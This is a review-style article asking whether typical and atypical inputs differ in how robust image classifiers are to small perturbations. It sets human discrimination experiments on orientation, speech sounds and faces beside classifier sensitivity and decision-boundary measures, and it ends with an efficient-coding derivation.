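# Input typicality and the robustness of neural networks to small perturbations

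## The question and the quantities being compared

A neural network classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs, such as photographs, into categories. Its robustness to small perturbations is how little its output changes when someone alters the input slightly without changing what it shows. Typicality is how common an input is, or how well it represents its category. People often find a small change harder to notice in an unusual stimulus than in a common one, although some experiments show the reverse. The question is whether typicality and robustness are similarly connected in neural network classifiers.

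Two photographs of the same dog can differ in how typical they are of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs on which researchers train and test classifiers. A close-up with the face in the centre of the frame is typical, while a photograph of the dog at a distance, among several other objects, is atypical. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) uses this contrast as an illustration. Photographers favour the close-up, and almost every ImageNet picture of a Tibetan terrier is one. No viewer would notice if both photographs were shifted by a single pixel. For each photograph, one can ask whether the shift changes any response inside the classifier, and whether it changes the classifier's answer, say from "terrier" to "fox".

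The two results can disagree. A system may respond weakly to the shift and still change its label because it was already close to switching, or respond strongly and keep its label because the leading category was far ahead of the rest.

### From an image to a label

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels enters the network as a list of 150,528 numbers, three per pixel. Each layer turns the list it receives into a new one, and these intermediate lists are the network's internal responses, or representations. The last layer produces one raw score, called a logit, for each category. The softmax function converts the logits z₁, z₂ and so on into probabilities pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which add up to one. The label is the category with the largest logit. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) defines the decision boundary between two categories as the set of inputs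 for which their scores are equal.

Some invented numbers show how the two questions come apart. Suppose the only categories are dog and fox.

| Photograph | Logits before (dog, fox) | Logits after (dog, fox) | Probability of dog | Label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close-up | 4.0, 1.0 | 3.5, 1.5 | 95.3% to 88.1% | dog |
| Distant | 2.1, 1.9 | 1.95, 2.05 | 55.0% to 47.5% | fox |

The logits of the close-up move more than three times as far, yet only the distant photograph changes label. Whether the label changes depends on the gap between the top two logits and how fast a perturbation can close it. In a linear classifier, the distance to the boundary equals the gap divided by the norm (length) of the gap's derivative with respect to the input. For a real network, this formula is a local approximation. An atypical input with a small gap and low sensitivity could therefore be either nearer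 to the boundary than a typical input or further from it.

### Measuring whether a change registers

The usual measure for people is the discrimination threshold, the smallest difference between two stimuli that an observer can detect reliably, meaning with some chosen level of accuracy. In *Comprehensive characterization of human color discrimination thresholds*, Hong, Bouhassira and colleagues (2026) showed eight participants three blob-shaped objects at a time, two of one colour and one of another, and asked for the odd one out. The researchers set the threshold at the colour difference that yields 66.7% correct answers, compared with a third from guessing. They also point out that a threshold reflects the change in the internal signal relative to internal noise, so a high threshold could result from a small change in the signal or from large noise.

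Fisher information measures how precisely a noisy response identifies the stimulus, and higher values allow lower thresholds. In *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) infer it from human data as the inverse square of the threshold, so halving the threshold quadruples the inferred information.

Most trained networks have no internal noise when in use, so they have no threshold in the human sense. Researchers instead measure representational sensitivity, which is how much an internal response changes for a given small change in the input. It is the norm of the derivative of the response with respect to the input. Benjamin and colleagues tested for efficient coding, the hypothesis that sensory systems give most of their limited precision to common stimuli. They rotated striped patterns slightly and computed the squared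 norm for each layer. If the same amount of Gaussian noise were added to every response, this squared norm would be proportional to Fisher information, which allows a comparison with people. The comparison assumes equal noise for common and unusual stimuli.

One can also take the derivative with respect to every pixel rather than a single feature such as orientation. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) does this for the class probabilities and uses the norm of the derivatives, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. This norm measures average-case sensitivity, because when independent Gaussian noise of small variance ε is added to each pixel, the expected squared change in the output is about ε times the squared norm.

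Measured sensitivity depends on whether one differentiates the network's logits or its probabilities. Novak and colleagues found that the same measure predicted test performance less well when computed on logits than on probabilities. The softmax function flattens near certainty. With two categories, the probability p changes at a rate of p(1 − p) per unit of logit gap, which is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.01 at 99% confidence. The probabilities for a close-up that the network classifies with near certainty can therefore change very little, even when its logits change as much as those of any other image.

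### Measuring whether the answer changes

Decision robustness is how much an input must change before the system assigns it a different category. Fawzi and colleagues measure it as the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the label, which is the distance from the input to the decision boundary.

To measure the flip rate, the experimenter instead fixes the perturbation and counts the share of inputs whose predicted category changes. Azulay and Weiss tested six networks on 1,000 images each, using one-pixel shifts and one-pixel changes of size, and the flip rate approached 30% under some of their procedures. Typicality also affects the flip rate. They also recorded the average change in the probability of the top category, because a flip might reflect only a near-tie between two categories.

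Both measures depend on how the experimenter chooses the perturbation. A random perturbation has a direction chosen by chance. A fixed perturbation, such as the one-pixel shift, is the same for every image. An adversarial perturbation is found by searching for a small change that alters a particular classifier's output on a particular image. Fawzi and colleagues proved that, where the decision boundary is not too curved, random noise that changes the label must be about √d times as long as the shortest perturbation that does so, where d is the number of input values. For the image above, which has 150,528 values, this factor is nearly 390. Their experiments on trained networks closely matched the prediction. An input can therefore keep its label under almost any random noise and still lie very close to the boundary. An attacker who can search a randomly chosen 1% of the dimensions needs a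 perturbation only about ten times as long as the shortest one.

Calling a perturbation "small" also requires stating how its size is measured. A one-pixel shift is invisible to a viewer, but in an image full of sharp edges it changes many pixel values substantially, so it can be larger in pixel distance than an adversarial perturbation.

### Adversarial examples, in networks and in people

An adversarial example is an input that carries an adversarial perturbation. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard way to make one. A program uses the derivatives of a trained classifier's output to find a change that lowers the probability of the correct category (an untargeted attack) or raises that of a chosen wrong one (a targeted attack). A limit, ε, keeps each colour value within a few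 steps of the original on a scale of 0 to 255. The network may then confidently label a photograph of an elephant as a clock, while people still recognise the elephant.

Small perturbations also influence people slightly. In one of their experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues showed participants two versions of the same photograph, one perturbed towards, for instance, "cat" and the other towards "truck", and asked which looked more like a cat or, in other blocks, more like a truck. When no colour value was altered by more than two steps, participants' choices matched the perturbation on 52% of trials, where chance is 50%. A network that was not used to make the images did so on 85.3%. Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, add that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. When people only had to name a single perturbed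 image, they made few mistakes even at 16 steps.

Earlier studies used more conspicuous alterations, and their interpretation was disputed. *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, a study of static-like patterns, collages and altered photographs, found that people can anticipate the labels that machines assign. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributed much of that agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, and found that it fell to near chance under tighter controls. The design of Veerabadran and colleagues is less open to this objection because people chose differently between the same two images depending on the question, although the effect is tiny.

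Adversarial training means training a network on adversarially perturbed inputs so that the perturbations don't change its answer. It can push the decision boundary away from the training images without putting it where people would. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which pairs of adversarially trained networks disagreed and asked 60 people to choose between the two categories. Each of the four networks matched individual choices about half the time. The average had to be close to half because the two networks in a pair gave opposite answers, so a comparison with 17 other robust networks is more informative. Those networks agreed with participants on 67.3% of judgments, while participants agreed with each other on 81.3%. Comparing decision robustness in people and networks therefore means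 comparing distances to boundaries that lie in different places.

### What counts as typical

There are at least five ways to measure typicality, and they can rank the same photographs differently.

Estimated density is the most literal measure of typicality: how probable an image is under a statistical model of all the images. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, trained such a model on ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Two copies trained on separate subsets gave nearly identical log probabilities, so the measure is stable. But sparse images get high probabilities and densely textured ones get low probabilities. The same ordering appears in *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026), with single objects on plain backgrounds at the top. By this measure, an odd-looking dog against a white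 wall could well be more typical than a Labrador in long grass.

Azulay and Weiss measured similarity to training examples by correlating the features that a standard network computes for an image just before its logits with those of the ten most similar training images. An even simpler measure is distance from a category's average, which Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) computed on pixel values in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*. Others use whether an input comes from a different dataset. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) trained networks on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested them on images of street numbers. Inputs from a different source than the training data are called out-of-distribution inputs.

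The remaining way to measure typicality is to ask people. In *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019) had 400 people pick the most or the least representative image from grids of nine. In a side study where 50 people judged identical grids, agreement was 80% on the least representative image but only 27% on the most representative, against 11% by chance.

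Carlini and colleagues also scored images with five automatic measures, which correlated strongly with one another and with the human choices. One of the five, distance to the decision boundary, is itself a measure of robustness, so using it to show that typical inputs are more robust would be circular. The five measures also don't always agree. For example, networks classify handwritten 1s with very high confidence, but a small perturbation is enough to change the classification.

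### Between categories, or far from both

Atypical inputs also differ in where they lie. If every photograph of a car or a truck were a point on a map, cars might cluster on the left and trucks on the right, with the boundary down the middle. An ambiguous input would lie between the categories. An outlying input would lie far from the training data but not between the categories, for instance well to the left of all the cars.

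Kwag and colleagues used both ambiguous and outlying images of cars and trucks. Their ambiguous images were those whose 50 nearest neighbours came closest to an even mix of the two categories. They made the outlying images by taking images near the average of their own category and moving them away from the average of the other by three times the distance between the two averages. They also mislabelled some ordinary images, which makes the label atypical but leaves the image unchanged. On the map, an ambiguous input is near the boundary almost by definition, while an outlying one may be further from it than an ordinary car. The outlying input's greater distance is only a presumption, because the network had no examples in that region and its boundary could bend anywhere there.

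The probabilities alone do not distinguish ambiguous inputs from outlying ones. Mukhoti and colleagues found that a digit classifier's probabilities are reliably spread out for ambiguous handwritten digits, but for pictures of clothing they can be anywhere from spread out to concentrated, depending on the training run. The distant dog is ambiguous if the objects around it are also plausible answers, and outlying if it is merely smaller and further off-centre than the dogs in the training set.

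Experimenters can measure human and machine responses to ambiguous images on one scale. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) used a series of images graded from rabbit to elephant. For each person or model, it estimated separately where along the series the response switches category and how sensitive the response is to the steps between images.

### Possible answers

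Classifiers might follow the common human pattern, in which small changes register less in atypical inputs, so their labels would hold steady. Small changes could instead produce larger internal responses in atypical inputs and flip their labels more easily. It is also possible that a change registers less in the distant dog than in the close-up but alters its label more often, because the leading category is barely ahead of the runner-up. The answer may differ between ambiguous and outlying inputs, or depend on the training data and the measure of typicality, in which case no single relation would hold for classifiers in general.

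## Human experiments on noticing small changes in common and unusual stimuli

### Orientation

People notice small tilts much more easily in lines that are nearly horizontal or vertical than in diagonal ones. Psychologists call this the oblique effect. Horizontal and vertical edges are also more common than diagonal ones in people's surroundings, so a stimulus counts as typical here if its orientation is common.

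In *Reduced Oblique Effect in Children with Autism Spectrum Disorders (ASD)* (2016), Sysoeva, Davletshina and colleagues measured the oblique effect in 36 typically developing boys aged roughly 7 to 14. Each boy saw a disc of black and white stripes for about a third of a second, then a second disc at a slightly different angle, and pressed a key to report whether the stripes had turned clockwise or anticlockwise. The first disc was vertical in one block of trials and tilted at 45° in another. A program adjusted the size of the turn until the boy answered correctly about 71% of the time. This threshold averaged 1.4° around vertical and 8.3° around 45°, almost six times as large. Individual thresholds ranged from 0.4° to 4.0° around vertical and from 1.7° to 17.4° around 45°.

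The 26 autistic boys in the same study had average thresholds of 4.4° around vertical and 10.2° around 45°, and the two groups differed reliably only around vertical. Across both groups, older boys had lower thresholds around vertical, while thresholds around 45° showed no clear change with age. This pattern is consistent with the idea that experience with common orientations sharpens perception of them, but comparing children of different ages cannot establish this.

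Sysoeva and colleagues covered their monitor with a mask that had a circular opening, so that viewers could not use the screen's vertical and horizontal edges as references for judging orientation. Leadbeater, McGraw and Ledgeway (2023), in *Assessing the reliability of web-based measurements of visual function*, had less control because 69 adults took their test at home on their own computers. Participants saw two striped patches, either one after the other or side by side, and chose the one that had a given standard orientation. The researchers tested differences of up to 5° around horizontal and vertical, but up to 25° around the diagonals, because pilot participants had found these much harder. The average thresholds for the two kinds of orientation differed by at least 3.35 standard deviations in every comparison; psychologists usually call a difference of 0.8 large. Eighteen people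 took the test both at home and in the laboratory, and in both places every one of them had lower thresholds for horizontal and vertical patches than for diagonal ones.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the task. In *Oblique effect in visual mismatch negativity*, about a dozen people read random numbers aloud while watching for a change of angle in a series of surrounding patches. Their thresholds were 10.1° for horizontal and vertical patterns and 16.6° for tilted ones, a ratio of only 1.6. *Variance predicts salience in central sensory processing* (Hermundstad, Briguglio and colleagues, 2014) puts the classical oblique effect, a difference in sensitivity to contours, at 10–20%. In all these experiments, people did worse with the unusual orientations.

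### Other features that vary in nature

Researchers have compared thresholds with frequency in the environment for several features, including orientation. In *Neural and perceptual signatures of efficient sensory coding*, Ganguli and Simoncelli (2016) used the efficient coding hypothesis to predict that thresholds should be inversely proportional to frequency. If one value of a feature is half as common as another, the smallest noticeable change around it should be twice as large.

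Ganguli and Simoncelli studied orientation, spatial frequency (how fine a pattern of stripes is), the frequency of a sound and the rate at which a sound fluctuates. They estimated how common each value is from three large image databases and from recordings of animal calls, background sounds and a walk around a suburban campus. They then compared these estimates with human thresholds published by other laboratories, and describe the match as remarkably accurate for all four. They also included the speed of moving images, but they could not measure how common each speed is and inferred it from the thresholds, so speed does not test whether thresholds depend on how common a value is.

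The researchers rescaled every prediction to fit the data, so the match is only in the shape of each curve. In addition, for features that run from small to large, the smallest noticeable change grows in proportion to the value (Weber's law). If large values also happen to be rare, thresholds will be higher for rare values whether or not rarity has any effect. Orientation does not run from small to large, so the agreement between its thresholds and natural frequency is stronger evidence.

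Hermundstad and colleagues measured typicality differently, by how much a visual pattern varies from one natural scene to another. They converted 724 photographs to black and white pixels, cut them into patches and measured how strongly neighbouring pixels were related, for instance how often a pixel matched the one beside it. These relations varied most for horizontal and vertical neighbours, then for diagonal neighbours, then for blocks of four pixels, and least for L-shaped groups of three.

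Four observers then looked for artificial textures that contained one such relation, against a background of random pixels. Each texture appeared for 120 milliseconds at the top, bottom, left or right, and each observer made 47,520 judgments. Observers were more sensitive to the relations that vary more between photographs of natural scenes. On a scale where 1 means that sensitivity and variation are exactly proportional, agreement was between 0.987 and 0.999. This fits the idea that perception reflects the environment, but it concerns how variable a feature is and does not show that a rare value of a feature is harder to discriminate than a common one.

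### Speech sounds of a foreign language

A contrast between two speech sounds is familiar to people whose language uses it and unfamiliar to others. *Do Infants Really Learn Phonetic Categories?* (Feldman, Goldwater and colleagues, 2021) reviews the evidence from infants. In one common design, an infant hears the same kind of sound repeatedly until the accompanying picture no longer holds their interest. The experimenter then changes the sound and checks whether the infant looks longer. Infants generally get worse at discriminating foreign vowels by 6 to 8 months and foreign consonants by 10 to 12 months. Their discrimination of native contrasts generally improves, though the review cites exceptions to both patterns.

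When English-speaking adults distinguish "r" from "l", they are more sensitive to changes in the third formant than in the second (formants are bands of strong frequencies in the voice). Japanese-speaking adults, whose language lacks this contrast, are about equally sensitive to both. Language experience seems to affect which acoustic differences stand out, so listeners may still hear some of the differences in a foreign contrast clearly.

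How well listeners discriminate two foreign sounds also depends on how the sounds fit their own language. In *Discrimination of English Vowel Contrasts in Chinese Listeners*, listeners assigned the English vowels of "seat" and "sit" to the same Chinese vowel but rated the first a better example of it (4.0 versus 3.1). They discriminated this pair more accurately than the vowels of "caught" and "cut", which they also assigned to a single Chinese vowel but rated as almost equally good examples. All four vowels were foreign, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain why listeners discriminated one pair better than the other.

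### Faces near and far from the average

Experimenters can set a face's typicality directly by averaging many photographs and then moving the face towards or away from the average. The results conflict. *Psychophysical evidence for a non-linear representation of facial identity* (Dakin and Omigie, 2009) describes one earlier study in which people found morphed faces harder to tell apart when the faces were further from the average. In another, people judged the spacing between the eyes equally well at any distance from the average, but their judgments of overall similarity were less sensitive near the average.

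Dakin and Omigie tried to settle the matter by testing faces at many distances from the average face. They marked 32 points on photographs of 64 men and warped the average face towards the shape of a particular man. At 0% identity the picture is the average face, at 100% it has that man's proportions, and beyond 100% it is a caricature. Four observers, including both researchers, saw three faces for half a second and picked the odd one out. Two of the faces were identical, with an identity level between 0% and 125%. The threshold was how much extra identity the third face needed for observers to pick it 82% of the time.

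For upright faces, thresholds fell and then rose as the identity level increased. Observers generally did best with faces in the middle of the range, which were neither average nor fully like the individual. The initial fall was statistically significant in 8 of 12 combinations of observer and face. For upside-down faces and photographic negatives, thresholds kept falling as the faces became more extreme.

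Dakin and Omigie suggest that when every face on the screen looks strange, observers can find the most distorted feature and compare only that feature. If so, a change in a very unusual face may be easy to notice because something in it already stands out, and noticing it would be weak evidence of how well people perceive unusual faces as wholes. The position of the best point also varied from face to face, and it remains uncertain because the study had only four observers and four faces.

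### Distortions in familiar, unfamiliar and inverted faces

Familiarity is another measure of typicality, because a viewer has seen a celebrity's face many times and a stranger's never. Diel and Lewis (2022), in *Familiarity, orientation, and realism increase face uncanniness by sensitizing to facial distortions*, recruited British and German participants and chose five celebrities well known in Britain but not in Germany and five for whom the reverse was true. The same photographs could therefore serve as familiar faces for one group and unfamiliar faces for the other, which rules out the familiar faces simply being easier pictures.

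Diel and Lewis distorted each face in four steps by moving the eyes apart and the mouth down. Participants saw one version of a face, then a different person's face as a distraction, then a version of the first face, and reported whether the two versions were exactly the same. Each participant completed 500 trials, half of them with upside-down faces. They analysed the answers of 50 people after excluding 16 who appeared to have guessed.

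People called the two versions identical less often as the difference between them grew, and this decline was steeper for upright faces and for familiar ones. Both interactions were statistically significant, and the one for orientation was clearly stronger. But when the researchers compared conditions at each step separately, familiarity made a significant difference only for upside-down faces at the largest distortion. Inversion had a clearer effect, but only for differences of two steps or more, so neither familiarity nor orientation made a significant difference at the smallest distortion.

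This experiment supports the common pattern for large distortions but provides little evidence of it for small ones. A one-step change may have been too hard to see in any of the faces, in which case the comparison could not have revealed a difference.

### Shapes and faces after recent exposure

An experimenter can also make a kind of stimulus typical for a few minutes by showing many examples of it, a procedure called adaptation. In *Adaptation decorrelates shape representations* (Mattar, Olkkonen and colleagues, 2018), 20 people watched computer-generated three-dimensional shapes for a minute, at five shapes per second. All were variations on one of two prototypes. Each trial began with four more seconds of such shapes. Participants then saw a test shape, followed by the same shape next to a prototype, and chose which of the two matched the test shape. The test shapes were blends of the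 two prototypes, and the researchers reduced the difference between test shape and prototype until participants began to make mistakes.

All 20 participants had lower thresholds for the class of shapes they had just been watching. The average reduction was 4.6 units on the blending scale for one prototype and 6.4 for the other. One class was easier than the other, but this cannot explain the result because every participant was tested with both.

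Adapting to faces does not reliably improve discrimination, according to earlier studies that Mattar and colleagues cite. It does change which faces look normal. *Visual adaptation and face perception* (Webster and MacLeod, 2011) reviews experiments in which people looked at a distorted face and then saw an ordinary one as distorted in the opposite direction. The shift can be 30% or more of the original distortion, and a few seconds of exposure can produce strong effects. After adapting, people also accept a different range of distorted pictures as possible photographs of a face. How typical a face looks therefore depends partly on what the viewer has seen in the last few minutes, so an experiment that shows hundreds of unusual faces may make them look less unusual as it goes on.

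### Vowels near the best example of their category

The perceptual magnet effect is the opposite pattern, in which listeners find it harder to tell two vowels apart when both are close to the best example of their category than when both are poor examples, even though the acoustic distance between the vowels is the same. Typicality in these experiments is a rating of how good an example each sound is.

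Feldman and colleagues report that six-month-olds learning English, like adults, are worse at telling apart sounds near a typical "ee" than sounds near an atypical one. According to *Neural Representation of the English Vowel Feature [High]*, infants of that age showed this effect more strongly for the best example of a vowel in the language around them, which suggests that exposure to a language influences the effect.

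The magnet effect is consistent with the findings on foreign speech because they involve different comparisons. An English speaker may distinguish "r" from "l" better than a Japanese speaker does, yet still have trouble distinguishing two excellent examples of "r". The foreign speech findings concern how typical a contrast between sounds is in the listener's language, while the magnet effect concerns how typical a sound is of its own category.

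Later studies found the magnet effect less dependable. Rodd and Chen (2023), in *Internal structure of intonational categories*, describe a study of the "ee" vowel in which listeners disagreed unusually often about which sounds were good examples and showed no magnet effect. In a study of the English "r", the effect was weaker for listeners who were less sure which sounds were good examples. A Finnish study detected the effect in brain responses only among listeners who labelled the vowels consistently. If listeners disagree about the best example, an experimenter who picks one for them may be testing the wrong part of the range.

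Rodd and Chen looked for the effect in a rising melody that Dutch speakers use on a single word. Five listeners rated 210 recordings to identify the best example. Ten others rated artificial variations on it, and their ratings fell with acoustic distance from the best example (correlation about −0.6). Fifteen more listeners then heard pairs of melodies, some near the best example and others near one of four poor examples, and reported whether they noticed a difference.

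The results depended on how extreme the poor examples were. For eight listeners, the poor examples still fell within the range of melodies that Dutch speakers had produced, and these listeners missed more differences near the best example, as the magnet effect predicts. For the other seven, the poor examples lay outside that range, and they missed more differences near the poor examples. With so few listeners in each group, this reversal could be due to chance. It would also fit a magnet effect that holds only among sounds people actually hear, with discrimination getting worse again for sounds outside that range.

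Rodd and Chen's statistical analysis of all 15 listeners found a magnet effect, but it also implies that listeners missed larger differences more often than smaller ones, which the researchers found hard to explain. Their separate analysis of accuracy implies the opposite on both points. By its coefficients, a listener would detect about 38% of small differences near the best example and only 31% near a poor one. A missed difference is a wrong answer, so the two analyses cannot both be right, and one of them may have the answers coded in reverse. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for a magnet effect.

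A further experiment tested 16 listeners on all the melodies, with 1,080 pairs each instead of 360. Only one listener clearly showed the magnet effect, and average discrimination was slightly but not significantly better near the best example. Rodd and Chen suggest that long exposure to many different melodies may have removed the effect. Earlier results for melodies in German and Italian were also mixed. In one Italian study, listeners showed the effect for one type of melody and the reverse for another.

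### Sounds at a category boundary

Small changes are often easiest to hear in ambiguous sounds. For example, experimenters can make a series of syllables that changes gradually from "ba" to "pa", mainly by varying voice onset time, the delay between the opening of the lips and the start of vibration in the throat. Listeners label the syllables "ba" up to some point and "pa" beyond it, and they discriminate two neighbouring syllables best when the two fall on opposite sides of that point. Researchers call this pattern categorical perception.

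Learning a language cannot fully explain the peak in discrimination near the boundary. Feldman and colleagues note that English-learning infants already show this peak at one and four months of age, and that a combined analysis of many studies found no sign that it sharpens during the first year. Nonhuman animals also show the peak. Hearing itself may therefore be more sensitive at that delay, which may be why languages have boundaries there.

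The boundary effect could also be mistaken for the magnet effect. A poor example of a vowel may lie closer to the next vowel, and people might discriminate well there for that reason alone, regardless of any effect of the best example. An experiment on the English vowels /i/ and /e/, which Rodd and Chen describe, separated the two effects. When each block of trials contained a narrower range of sounds, the peak in discrimination at the boundary disappeared, but discrimination remained poor near the best examples.

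At a boundary between categories, good discrimination occurs together with unstable labels, because a listener hears a small change from one syllable to the next and also gives the second syllable a different name. Within a category, a listener may hear a change clearly and still use the same name.

### Distinctive faces

Most of the evidence for the common claim that distinctive faces are easier to tell apart comes from memory studies. *Investigating the neural effects of typicality and predictability* (Ficco, Li and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies in which people recognise distinctive faces more accurately than typical ones, and usually faster. One possible reason is that typical faces resemble one another, so people more often mistake a new typical face for one they have seen. This difficulty in telling one person from another does not show that people would miss a small alteration to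 a typical face.

Dakin and Omigie tested this more directly. Twelve people repeatedly picked the most distinctive face from a grid until none was left, which gave each face a distinctiveness score. In the discrimination task, thresholds were generally lower for faces with higher scores. A curve based on distinctiveness accounted for 50% of the variance in the best thresholds and 29% of the variance in thresholds measured from the average face.

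Dakin and Omigie expressed thresholds as a percentage of the distance between a face and the average face, which weakens this result. If a distinctive face lies further from the average, 10% of that distance is a larger physical change than it is for a typical face. Observers who were equally sensitive to physical changes in every face would then have lower thresholds for distinctive faces on this scale.

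### Rarely presented sounds

Stilp and Kluender (2016), in *Stimulus Statistics Change Sounds from Near-Indiscriminable to Hyperdiscriminable*, made sounds atypical by playing them rarely and by giving them an unusual combination of properties. The sounds varied in tone colour and in how abruptly they began and died away. In 18 of the sounds, the two properties changed together, so a listener could predict one from the other. Two more sounds broke this pattern, although neither property had an unusual value on its own. Listeners judged pairs of sounds in three blocks of trials. The unusual pair appeared either in all three blocks or only in the third.

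The table gives the share of correct answers in the block where listeners first heard the unusual pair. The first row comes from an earlier experiment with the same sounds.

| Departure from the pattern | First heard | Unusual pair | Ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | First block | 60.0% | 67.0% |
| Slight | Third block | 62.8% | 66.3% |
| Extreme | First block | 70.3% | 62.8% |
| Extreme | Third block | 79.5% | 69.0% |

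Rarity alone did not help listeners tell the sounds apart. When the unusual sounds departed only slightly from the pattern, listeners discriminated them no better than ordinary sounds, even after a long delay (the difference in the second row is not statistically significant). When the departure was extreme, listeners did better with the unusual pair, and better still when it was also rare. The 79.5% is also higher than the 69.0% from an earlier experiment, in which the two properties were unrelated and so no combination was unusual. Stilp and Kluender cite a similar finding that people discriminated bursts of noise better when their loudness levels or time intervals were rare, but only if these were different enough from the common ones.

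The results for extreme sounds are the opposite of those for shapes, where recent exposure to a class improved discrimination within it. The cause can't be identified because the experiments differ in too many ways. Besides testing vision rather than hearing, the shape experiment had participants watch a rapid stream without responding, while listeners had to judge every pair. The results for sounds that departed only slightly from the common ones are closer to the shape results, because the more familiar sounds had the advantage, at least when all the sounds were equally frequent. Discrimination of unusual stimuli may therefore depend on how much they differ from the common ones.

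### Detecting, recognising and naming

Several of these disagreements arise because the experiments give people different tasks. Typical faces have an advantage when the task is to detect that a face is present. In *The role of expansion and adaptability of face-space for individual differences*, Ficco, Ramon and colleagues (2025) asked 52 people to press a key as soon as they saw an upright face, but not for an upside-down face or a chair. Each face had been shifted a third of the way towards the average to make it typical, or the same distance away to make it distinctive. People responded 3 milliseconds faster to typical faces, with an average response time of 347 milliseconds. The difference was statistically reliable but tiny, at 0.09 standard deviations. The review by Ficco, Li and colleagues also finds that people categorise typical objects faster and more accurately, although they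 recognise individual faces better when the faces are distinctive.

Noticing that two faces differ is also separate from deciding that they belong to different people. *Face dissimilarity judgments are predicted by representational distance* found that people often judged moderately different faces to show the same person. This tolerance is useful because a person's face changes with age, weight and the season.

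Familiarity affects naming in a way one might not expect from its effect on noticing changes. *How familiarity warps representation in the face space* (Chauhan, Kotlewska and colleagues, 2020) blended photographs of three graduate students with photographs of strangers, in steps of 10%. Fifteen people who knew the students saw each blend for one second and chose which original face it resembled more. If familiarity made people quick to see a friend in an ambiguous picture, they would have chosen the friend more than half the time when the blend was equal.

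Participants chose the friend only 41.3% of the time. The comparison value for blends of two strangers is 50%, which the researchers fixed by design because neither stranger had a special role. The 8.7-point difference has a wide margin of error, from 1.1 to 17.6 points. For blends with 40% of one face, participants chose that face 16.3% of the time if it was the friend's and 20.2% if it was a stranger's. Most of the other steps showed no clear difference.

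People therefore seem to accept a narrower range of pictures as a friend than as a stranger. If a friend's photograph were gradually changed into a stranger's, people's answer would change slightly sooner than if the stranger's were changed into the friend's. A familiar face would then have lower decision robustness in that direction, even though people can recognise a friend across large changes in lighting, angle and image quality. Chauhan and colleagues take their result as a sign that people perceive small departures from a familiar face as larger than they are. If so, this exaggerated perception explains both the greater sensitivity and the earlier change of answer. However, the experiment measured only the answers, so it cannot separate greater sensitivity from a stricter standard for calling someone a friend.

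### What the designs can show

Most of these experiments vary one feature at a time, such as the angle of a set of stripes or the position of a face on a line through the average face. Hermundstad and colleagues tested the widest range of features, with nine measures of how neighbouring pixels are related, but they used artificial textures. A threshold for one feature does not show how sensitive a person is to other changes in the same picture. Someone who easily notices a wider gap between the eyes of an unusual face might miss a change in its skin texture. Small perturbations of a photograph can change thousands of pixel values in any combination, and these experiments test very few of those combinations.

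Participants also usually judge whether two stimuli differ, which does not show whether the change would alter how they classify the stimulus. The experiments on category boundaries and on blends of two faces do record how people classify each stimulus, but they change the stimulus by moving it towards another category. In a series of blends from a friend's face to a stranger's, the last picture really does show the stranger, so a change of answer along the way is not necessarily an error, whereas it would be after a small perturbation.

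Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to name whole perturbed photographs, but they designed the experiment to vary the perturbation, not how typical the photographs were. To measure a human counterpart to a classifier's flip rate directly, an experiment would need to make the same small changes to typical and atypical photographs from the same categories, and record the category people report before and after. It would also need to treat ambiguous and outlying photographs as separate conditions.

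## Explanations of the human results

People discriminate best around common orientations, but they often discriminate worst around the best example of a vowel. Explanations of the orientation results are usually based on how often each stimulus occurs, while explanations of the vowel results are based on the categories that listeners need to recognise. The two approaches make opposite predictions for ambiguous stimuli. Research on faces has led to two other explanations, one based on saturated responses and the other on crowding among remembered faces.

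### Giving precision to common stimuli

The efficient coding hypothesis treats precision as a limited resource. Let x be a feature such as the angle of a line, p(x) its density in the environment (how often values near x occur), and J(x) the Fisher information that the sensory response carries about x. The hypothesis gives a prediction only once we state what the sensory system maximises and what limits it.

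The usual objective is the information that the response carries about x. When noise is low, this is approximately a constant plus ∫ p(x) log √J(x) dx, the average of log √J over the stimuli that occur. Because of the logarithm, doubling √J at some value of x adds the same amount of information whether √J was high or low, so equal increases in √J add less information as √J grows.

The usual constraint is that C = ∫ √J(x) dx is fixed. Discrimination thresholds are proportional to 1/√J(x), so C is proportional to the number of just-noticeable steps across the range. The system can therefore change where the steps fall, but not increase their number.

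To find the best placement, consider moving a little precision from one value of x to another. Each unit added to √J at x increases the objective by p(x)/√J(x). If this ratio were higher at one value than at another, moving precision there would increase the information. At the optimum, the ratio must therefore equal the same constant, λ, everywhere, which means that √J(x) = p(x)/λ. Over the whole range, p(x) adds up to 1 and √J(x) adds up to C, so λ = 1/C and

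√J(x) = C p(x), which makes the threshold proportional to 1/p(x).

For example, suppose that 80% of stimuli fall in one range, 20% fall in another of equal width, and there are 10 units of √J to divide between them. Giving 8 units to the common range and 2 to the rare one yields an average log √J of 1.80. An equal split yields 1.61, and a split of 9 to 1 yields 1.76. With the best split, 8 to 2, thresholds are four times as high in the rare range as in the common one.

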